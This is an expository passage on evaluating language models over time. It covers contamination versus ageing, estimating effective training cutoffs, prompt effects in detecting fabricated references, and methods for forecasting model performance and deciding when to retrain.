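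A team deciding whether to replace the model needs to know the cause. If the model has aged, it really has become less useful on current inputs. If the earlier questions leaked, it was never better than 60%. Two comparisons help to separate the causes:

| Cause of the fall | New questions, written the same way for both periods | Original questions, given to a model with a cutoff one year later |
|---|---|---|
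| Ageing | The fall remains | The fall comes a year later |
| Leaked questions | The fall disappears | The fall comes a year later, if the newer questions have leaked too |
| Change in how questions were written | The fall disappears | The fall stays at the same date |

The first comparison is harder to do well because new questions can differ from the old ones in difficulty as well as wording.

### Copied questions and rewritten ones

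*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of question about the same scientific papers. The researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted to arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into 1,643 problems, each with one definite answer and at least five steps of reasoning. They then tested eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, on these problems.

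Accuracy was higher on papers from after the cutoff, by an average of 2.2 percentage points over both subjects (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 16 combinations of model and subject as independent although the models answered the same questions. In physics, all eight models did better on the later papers, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results. That would make the later questions easier, which could have hidden a small decline.

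They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five important terms from each paper's abstract. On 400 of the same papers, the accuracy of three models fell after the cutoff by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points. With 2,000 blanks divided evenly between the two periods, the standard error of such a difference would be about 2 points, so none of these drops, taken alone, is clearly more than chance. The evidence is stronger for abstracts from an earlier dataset, RealMath, on which the accuracy of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

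Zhang and colleagues also tested LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems on which earlier work had found a clear decline after the cutoff. They had o4-mini rewrite 400 problem statements so that the same code would still solve them. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline, though Zhang and colleagues present this result only in a chart.

Rewriting the problems can remove a decline by preventing recall or by making them harder, so the scores on both sides of the cutoff matter. Suppose a model scores 70% before the cutoff and 60% after it on the original problems, and 60% and 58% on the rewritten ones. Rewriting lowered the score by 10 points before the cutoff but only 2 after it. Memory of the wording could explain that 8-point difference, but the 2-point fall that remains on the rewritten problems must have another explanation.

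Rewording a question can't supply a recent fact needed to answer it. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events, then rewrote the questions but left the options unchanged. With the rewritten questions, GPT-4o mini's fall after the cutoff shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points, about two-thirds of its original size. GPT-4's fall of 1.0 point became a rise of 2.8 points.

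They examined the role of memory more directly using OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. They chose 40 papers from those data and created one question of each kind per paper. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an answer, to rank the papers within a sample of 10,000 training documents. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the problems written by a language model. A blanked abstract shares most of its words with the paper, so some of this difference may reflect overlapping text rather than recall.

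These experiments make it hard to use a decline as a test for contamination. A decline on copied questions is consistent with contamination. But the absence of a decline on rewritten questions doesn't show that the model hadn't seen the source, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly reject that inference. Their results also don't show how much training on a paper helps a model solve a new problem based on it. All 40 papers in the OLMo 2 test were in the training data, so there were no unseen papers for comparison.

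### Why a cutoff is not one date

These comparisons all depend on knowing when a model's training data end. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) gave the earliest detailed evidence that the announced date can be misleading. They define a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. For each month, they dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest across articles. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

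Cheng and colleagues found that Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile dataset matched Wikipedia from March 2020, the date of the copy in that dataset. But the RedPajama models matched Wikipedia from 2019, even though their training data included a copy from March 2023. The researchers searched the training data and found two causes. New releases of the web archive Common Crawl contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. The training data can therefore contain several old versions of an article for each new one.

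Excluding a source from a model's training data doesn't necessarily remove its content. FalconRW's developers left out Wikipedia's website, but the model still matched versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 because other sites had copied them.

This method needs the probability that the model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimate cutoffs from a model's answers instead:

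1. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model write about 8,400 questions from them. By hand, they selected 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict before the event, about seven a week.
2. Each model answers every question, with an instruction to admit when it doesn't know.
3. A second language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for agreement with the correct one.
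4. They put the scores in order of event date and run a change-point algorithm called PELT, which looks for dates where the average score shifts.
5. They count refusals separately, because a model may refuse to discuss events that were in its training data.

PELT chooses the number of changes and their dates together. For shifts in an average, a standard version minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}\;\sum_{i \in \text{segment } j} (s_i - \bar{s}_j)^2 + \beta K$$

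where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{s}_j$ is the average score in segment $j$, $K$ is the number of changes and $\beta$ is a penalty for each one. Suppose eight answers in date order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. Treated as one segment, they have an average of 1 and a sum of squares of 6. A change after the fourth answer reduces the sum to 1.5. With a penalty of 3, the total is 4.5, so the algorithm accepts the change. No second change would save enough to justify another penalty.

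The table compares the detected changes with the cutoff that each developer declares and the one the model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
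| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues interpret such steps as partial cutoffs. They think the developer may have trained the model on data up to early 2023, then added a smaller amount of later text.

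That explanation is uncertain because 12 of the 35 models, from nine companies, had their first change in February 2023, and nine companies probably didn't all finish a stage of training in the same month. The companies may have used similar web data, or the questions may have become harder at that point, which could also lower scores at the same date in models with different cutoffs. But harder questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Grok-4 and GPT-4o showed no change then.

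Refusals can also create a false cutoff. Google declares a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the last detected change is in June 2024, after which the model refused 99% of the questions. Its score after June can't show whether it lacked the facts or had learned to refuse questions about recent events.

### When the prompt matters as much as the date

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models can detect fabricated references in scientific papers. The main danger is a false positive, in which a model classifies a real paper as fake. Four models received the same 150 references, and only the prompt varied. The real papers were mostly from 2021 to 2023. The table shows each model's false-positive rate, counting only the real papers for which it gave a verdict.

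| Model | Usual prompt | No list of error types | "Uncertain" encouraged | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.9% | 76.8% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 10.1% |

For three of the models, wording alone moved the rate by 10 to 37 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

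Switching to newer papers changed the false-positive rate about as much as changing the prompt did. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was 41% on the full set of papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. A study that used different prompts for the two periods could have hidden this increase or doubled it.

The choice of metric could also have hidden the decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 50% of the fabricated references in the older set and 84% in the newer one, but its false-positive rate rose from 10% to 60% because it was calling most unfamiliar papers fake. A benchmark with only fabricated references would have shown an improvement, even though the model hadn't become better at the task.

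Kim and colleagues then added a reminder that the model has a training cutoff and should answer "uncertain" if a paper might be more recent. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate on the newer papers dropped from 76% to zero, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the newer references and 53% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, giving that answer for 49% of the newer references and 9% of the older ones.

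A recent cutoff did not ensure good results. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff was August 2025, wrongly flagged 41% of the valid papers from 2024 and 2025. It flagged 28% even of those from 2024 or earlier, well before its cutoff. GPT-5.1 flagged twice as many of the same papers (56%), but the two models may differ in much more than their cutoffs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same false-positive rates on older and newer papers. They may have seen the newer papers in training, or they may be less inclined to reject unfamiliar ones. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues gave each model only the titles and years of 150 recent papers and asked who wrote them. Opus recalled the authors for 29% of the papers. It accepted 91% of the papers it recalled and 84% of those it didn't, so memory explains little of its low false-positive rate. Sonnet recalled the authors for only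 10%, and accepted 87% of those papers but 50% of the rest. A model may have seen a paper without being able to name its authors, so this test reduces the uncertainty about contamination but doesn't remove it.

Unannounced changes by the provider can also look like ageing or hide it. Between May and September 2026, Opus's false-positive rate on the older papers rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, with the same model name, prompt and settings. In May, its rate on the newer papers was 7.3%, almost the same as on the older ones. Comparing that May rate with the September rate for the older papers would make the model seem eight points better on recent work.

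Sometimes the date itself causes the error. When Kim and colleagues tested biomedical references from 2026, most models flagged nearly all the real papers, and 89% of these mistakes came with an explanation that the date was in the future or after the model's cutoff. The results could be mistaken for a weakness in biomedicine, but on biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, only 2% of mistakes came with such an explanation, and most of the models did about as well as on machine-learning papers, or better.

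### Biases toward old or recent information

A model can have learned both an old fact and its replacement and still tend to give one of them. According to Prior and colleagues, who wrote the German statute questions, Zhu and colleagues found two biases with FreshBench. *Nostalgia bias* is better performance on older data, which makes scores fall as the data gets newer. *Neophilia bias* is a tendency to favour recent information. If a model answers a question about 2019 with the official who took over in 2024, that lowers its score for the earlier period. A later decline then looks smaller because it starts from a lower score.

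According to Pęzik and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues treated each model's release date as its training cutoff. If a model's training data end nine months before release, this method counts nine months of unseen material as seen. That lowers the score for the period before release and makes the decline after it look smaller.

The bias can come from the way a system selects documents. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who added invented publication dates to passages without otherwise changing the text. Language models that ranked the passages by relevance moved those with recent dates up the list.

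On the statute questions themselves, the advantage for recent cases was statistically significant only when the models used web search. The average difference was just 4 to 6 points, so Prior and colleagues don't claim to have found a general bias in the models.

### What web search changes

A dated benchmark run without search measures what a model learned in training and how it uses that knowledge. If the model can search, the score also depends on the queries, what the search engine returns and how the model handles conflicting pages. A good score on recent questions then shows that the whole system can find current information, but is no evidence that the model's own knowledge has stayed current. The search may also return a published copy of the test answers.

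Two models tested "with web search" may also have used very different search systems. In the statute tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models chose when to search and what to search for. DeepSeek's model had no search tool of its own, so a script ran a Google search and added short extracts to the prompt. These different setups could explain part of any difference between the models' scores.

Search can introduce errors of its own. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five database lookups for each reference. With lookups, the model caught 97% of the fabricated references, up from 84%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. It tended to call a paper fake if even one database had no record of it. Some databases take weeks or months to add new preprints, so recent papers would be wrongly flagged more often even if the model had no training cutoff.

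### Controls to report

A study that attributes a decline to ageing should give readers enough information to rule out the alternatives:

1. Use one method to write the questions for every period, and name any language model involved. Report scores for copied and rewritten versions on both sides of the cutoff.
2. Test at least two similar models with different cutoffs on the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 has a cutoff of October 2023 and its successor R1-0528 one of July 2024, so questions from the months between are new only to the first. If the first model falls behind mainly in those months, harder questions are an unlikely cause.
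3. Give both the declared cutoff and an estimated one, and repeat the analysis without the months between them.
4. Check whether the model can recall the test items or their sources.
5. Report refusals and each kind of error separately for each period.
6. Try several prompts, using every prompt on every period.
7. Run all the periods close together in time, and publish the dates and exact model versions.
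8. State whether the model had search access. If it did, publish the pages it retrieved and a second set of results without search.
9. Calculate uncertainty in a way that allows for several models answering the same questions, for example by resampling whole questions rather than individual answers.

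## Predicting the next period from dated results

A time-split benchmark gives a deployed model one score for each past period, which fills one row of the $A(s,t)$ table. A team deciding whether to keep the model has to predict the next score in that row. Teams usually average all the past scores. This uses the most data, but if performance is changing, the older scores come from traffic the model no longer receives. The latest score alone is more up to date, but it has more sampling error because it comes from fewer labels.

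### How many months to average

Suppose the complaint classifier's accuracy is near 80% and falls by one point a month, and the team labels 100 random messages a month. The standard error of one month's score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100}$, or 4 points. Averaging $m$ months divides this by $\sqrt{m}$, but the average then describes an earlier time. As Nau explains in *Forecasting with moving averages* (2014), the scores in such an average lie $(m+1)/2$ months before the month they are meant to predict. With a fall of one point a month, the forecast is therefore $(m+1)/2$ points too high. The root-mean-square error combines the two problems:

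$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{m+1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{4^2}{m}}$$

| Months averaged | Forecast too high by | Standard error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 6.6 |

A three-month average is best here, but only for this rate of decline and this number of labels. If accuracy were stable, the twelve-month average would have an error of only 1.2 points. With the same decline and 1,000 labels a month, the latest month alone would be best, with an error of 1.6 points.

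Simple exponential smoothing keeps all the past scores but gives older ones less weight. After each month's score $Y_t$, the team updates its estimate:

$$L_t = \alpha Y_t + (1-\alpha)L_{t-1}$$

The forecast for next month is $L_t$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the latest score has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and so on. In this example, the forecast has the same error as the three-month average.

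Neither method accounts for the decline continuing. A straight line fitted to twelve months and extended by one would have an error of 2.5 points, because the decline in the example is perfectly steady. A line fitted to only three months would have an error of 6.1 points, because three noisy scores give a poor estimate of the slope.

### Letting the data choose the window

A team doesn't know in advance how fast accuracy is changing. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the window from the labelled results themselves:

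1. For each window of the latest $k$ months, compute the average score $\hat\mu_k$.
2. Compute an allowance for sampling error, $\hat\psi_k$. In their experiments this is $\hat v_k\sqrt{2\ln(20)/n_k}$, where $n_k$ is the number of labels in the window and $\hat v_k$ is the standard deviation of the individual results.
3. Compare the window with every shorter one. Any difference larger than the two allowances combined counts as evidence that the older data are out of date:

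$$\hat\phi_k = \max_{i \le k}\; \max\big(0,\; |\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_i| - \hat\psi_k - \hat\psi_i\big)$$

4. Use the window with the smallest total, $\hat\phi_k + \hat\psi_k$.

Suppose the team labels 1,000 messages a month, and accuracy was 90% for nine months and then 70% for the latest three. Ignoring random variation, four of the twelve windows give these values, in percentage points:

| Window | Average score | Sampling allowance | Evidence of staleness | Total |
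|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 70 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 months | 75 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 85 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 |

The method chooses three months, which is exactly the period since the fall.

The method works less well on the slow decline in the first example. The twelve-month average there is 5.5 points above the latest month's accuracy, which is less than the two allowances combined, about 12 points with 100 labels a month. The method would therefore usually average all twelve months and overestimate current accuracy by 5.5 points. Han and colleagues prove that the method's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best window's error, which allows an overestimate of this size.

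The method was tested on choosing between models in two tasks. In one, the models estimated the weekly share of arXiv machine-learning papers that concern deep learning. In the other, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai from 16 years of sales. The table gives the average error of the chosen model, on a different scale for each task.

| Window used to choose the model | arXiv papers | Dubai apartments |
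|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| All data | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window did reasonably well on both tasks, though it was not the best on either. A fixed window of 64 periods was best for the papers but among the worst for the apartments. A fixed window of 16 periods would have done as well as the adaptive one on both, but a team could not have known that beforehand.

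Data from before a known change can still improve a forecast. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows this for regression. Suppose accuracy dropped from 80% to 78% a month ago. An estimate from the 100 labels collected since then has an error of about 4 points. Adding the previous month's 100 labels makes the estimate one point too high on average but reduces its total error to about 3 points. Older data help less when the drop is larger or when the team has more labels from after it.

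Han and colleagues estimate performance in the current period, not the next one, and their method makes no use of trends or seasonal patterns.

### How quickly scores go out of date

Thomas and colleagues studied forecasts of the next period for language models. The documents in their three web collections (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC) drifted in words and topics, and also became longer and easier to compress. In the two collections that extend past 2022, the estimated share of AI-written text rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but the drift had begun years earlier. The researchers expected recent test scores to predict the next period better than older scores, because their single-year models had transferred worst to distant years, especially later ones.

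To measure how quickly a score goes out of date, Thomas and colleagues used each model's score on one year's data as the forecast for a later year. They used their twelve dated datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents and answering questions about company accounts. They tested 13 open-weight models and ran six of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes the 19 "models" in the results. The forecast errors grew with each additional year as the gap widened from one year to eight.

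Monthly scores became outdated just as gradually, with no particular age at which they stopped being useful. The largest forecast errors grew the most, with the 90th-percentile error rising by 2.5 points over 48 months of ageing.

An outdated score can be too low as well as too high. The two GPT-5.6 models' scores fell on scientific citations and rose on news questions, and in both cases the latest year's score was the best single-year predictor of the next year's.

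The effect was much larger on LiveCodeBench, the dated programming benchmark, where Thomas and colleagues used published results for 28 models from May 2023 to April 2025. After they grouped related models into families, a one-month-old score differed from the next month's score by 8.2 points on average, and a twelve-month-old score by 18.7 points.

### The average, the latest score and a forecast

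Thomas and colleagues next compared methods for predicting the next period's score using only scores from earlier periods. One method, persistence, uses the latest score as the forecast. Others include damped Holt, which extends the recent trend but assumes it will fade, and ARIMA, which predicts from past scores and past forecasting errors. Another, Chronos-2, is a neural network pretrained on many time series. According to *Chronos-2* (2025), it needs no training on the new series and can draw on patterns in related series when the new one is short.

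The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | Yearly, 12 datasets | Monthly, 10 datasets | Monthly, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped Holt | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
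| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Forecasting from the latest score alone, rather than the average of all past scores, reduced the error by 35% for yearly forecasts, 20% for monthly ones and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. On the main datasets, the reduction was only about one point for yearly forecasts and 0.4 points for monthly ones, so a team choosing between models that differ by ten points could ignore it.

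For monthly forecasts on the main datasets, every forecasting method beat using the latest score as the forecast. This fits the worked example, since a month has fewer items than a year, which makes its score noisier, and some averaging helps. Simple exponential smoothing came within 0.04 points of Chronos-2, and a team can do it in a spreadsheet. For yearly forecasts, extending a straight line was much worse than assuming no change.

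Some LiveCodeBench problems are older than the models' training cutoffs, so leaked answers could have raised the early scores and made the long-run average look like a worse predictor than it is. Thomas and colleagues repeated the comparison using only months after each model's cutoff, both as history and as targets. Predicting from the latest score still gave 39% less error than predicting from the long-run average. When every month had the same number of problems, the reduction was about 37%.

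### Choosing between models

A better forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice of model. On the monthly data, the latest score gave smaller forecasting errors than the long-run average, yet it picked the best model less often. An example with two models shows how this can happen:

| | Model A | Model B | Average error | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy next month | 81 | 78 | – | – |
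| Forecast from all past months | 87 | 84 | 6.0 | A |
| Forecast from the latest month | 80 | 82 | 2.5 | B |

The long-run average is six points too high for both models, so it still ranks them correctly. The latest month's results are closer overall, but they are too high for one model and too low for the other, so choosing by them leads to the wrong model.

Thomas and colleagues separated these two kinds of error. For each dataset and period, they subtracted the average forecasting error over all 19 models from each model's error, leaving the error specific to that model. The average error cannot change the ranking. The table shows how much each method reduced the error relative to the long-run average, before and after this subtraction.

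| Method | Total error | Model-specific error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score, yearly | 35.1% | 25.5% |
| Chronos-2, yearly | 37.1% | 23.0% |
| Latest score, monthly | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2, monthly | 38.2% | 23.3% |

Most of the advantage of using the latest month's results came from tracking how hard the month was overall, which helps predict scores but not rank models. Chronos-2 also reduced model-specific error and improved the choice of model at both time scales.

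Picking the second-best model matters little if it is nearly as good as the best. Thomas and colleagues therefore also measured regret, the difference in accuracy between the chosen model and the one that turned out best. They call a choice high-regret if this difference is more than two points. Choosing model B in the example is high-regret because its accuracy is three points below the best model's. For yearly choices, using the latest score or a forecaster roughly halved the rate of high-regret choices. For monthly choices, using Chronos-2 reduced the rate, but using the latest score increased it.

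Their worst case was classifying arXiv papers by title. Selecting by long-run average meant using Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Llama had done better on the oldest papers, which kept its average ahead.

Rankings can also stay stable over a year. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan et al., 2026) compared search models on the same technical questions using document collections from October 2024 and October 2025. On one measure, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.978, so only about 1% of pairs of models swapped places. Although the documents had changed considerably, the newer collection still supported all but one of the questions, often with material from a different software project. Kuissi and colleagues judged the documents' relevance again for the new collection, so the result doesn't show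 that the old judgements would have remained usable.

A team choosing between two models can reduce the noise by scoring both on the same messages and tracking the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language models in general. Suppose that on 100 messages, model A alone is right on six and model B alone is right on three. The three-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points. If each model had been tested on its own sample of 100 messages and had an accuracy near 80%, the standard error would be about 5.7 points.

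Han and colleagues apply their adaptive window to the difference between two models' scores. If both scores fall by a point a month, the difference stays the same, so a team can average it over a year, even though a year's average of either model's own score would be out of date. To compare more than two models, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons.

### Deciding when to retrain

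The choice may also be between the current model and one that hasn't been trained yet. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast the missing entries of the $A(s,t)$ table, including whole rows for future models. Their predictor uses the training period, the test period, the gap between them and a measure of drift. It is usually a linear regression, because they expect a team to have at most 10 to 20 past datasets and models.

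An operator can then use the forecasts to compare the cost of retraining with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. At 200 messages a day, a new model that is two points more accurate avoids about 120 mistakes a month. If retraining costs as much as 1,000 mistakes, it takes more than eight months to recover that cost, and a drift alarm alone would not be a good reason to retrain. Regol and colleagues also account for the forecasts' uncertainty, and report lower total costs than existing methods on seven datasets.

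Recent labels may be more useful than old ones for training the new model. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using the same number of examples from either the latest year or all previous years. Training on the latest year's examples gave an average of 2.6 points higher accuracy on the following year's data.

In pretraining, the benefit of recent data depended on the subject. Thomas and colleagues compared training on the last five years of web text with training on everything available. The most recent yearly test identified the better option for the following year in 97% of cases. On general web text, five-year-old tests did so in only 51% of cases, which is about chance, but on medical and scientific papers they remained as reliable as the most recent test.

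### Where forecasts fail

Thomas and colleagues' work is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Most of the data in its twelve main datasets come from before the models' release, so its forecasts on them are weak evidence of how a model's performance changes after deployment. The LiveCodeBench results from after the training cutoff are closer to deployment, but they cover one subject and less than two years.

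Forecasting also requires a series of past scores. Thomas and colleagues made forecasts only where they had at least five consecutive years or twelve consecutive months of scores. A team that has just launched a classifier won't have this history unless it can run the model on older labelled messages. Those scores may mislead if the messages predate the model's training cutoff, because a forecaster could mistake a single drop at the cutoff for a continuing decline.

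Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that scores and outcomes alone can't show whether such a drop comes from leaked answers. A model legitimately knows more about events soon after its cutoff than about later ones, which can produce the same drop. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' cutoffs. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier questions, the pattern that auditors usually take as a sign of leakage.

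Forecasts also need recent labels. In the first example, if labels arrive a month late, the forecast must be made two months ahead. The error then rises from 4.1 to 4.5 points with one month of data and from 3.1 to 3.8 points with three.

No method that uses only past scores can predict a sudden break. Suppose the classifier's accuracy has been 80% for a year, and on 1 July the company adopts a new labelling policy that reduces it to 65%. Every method in this section would forecast about 80% for July and be 15 points too high. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the period they forecast, since otherwise the forecaster would need to know what kinds of break are likely.

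The methods recover at different speeds. Once July's labels are in, the forecast for August is about 65% using the latest score, 75% using the three-month average and still almost 79% using the twelve-month average. An alarm on the labelled error rate can prompt the team to discard the older scores sooner, but only after the break has begun to cause mistakes.
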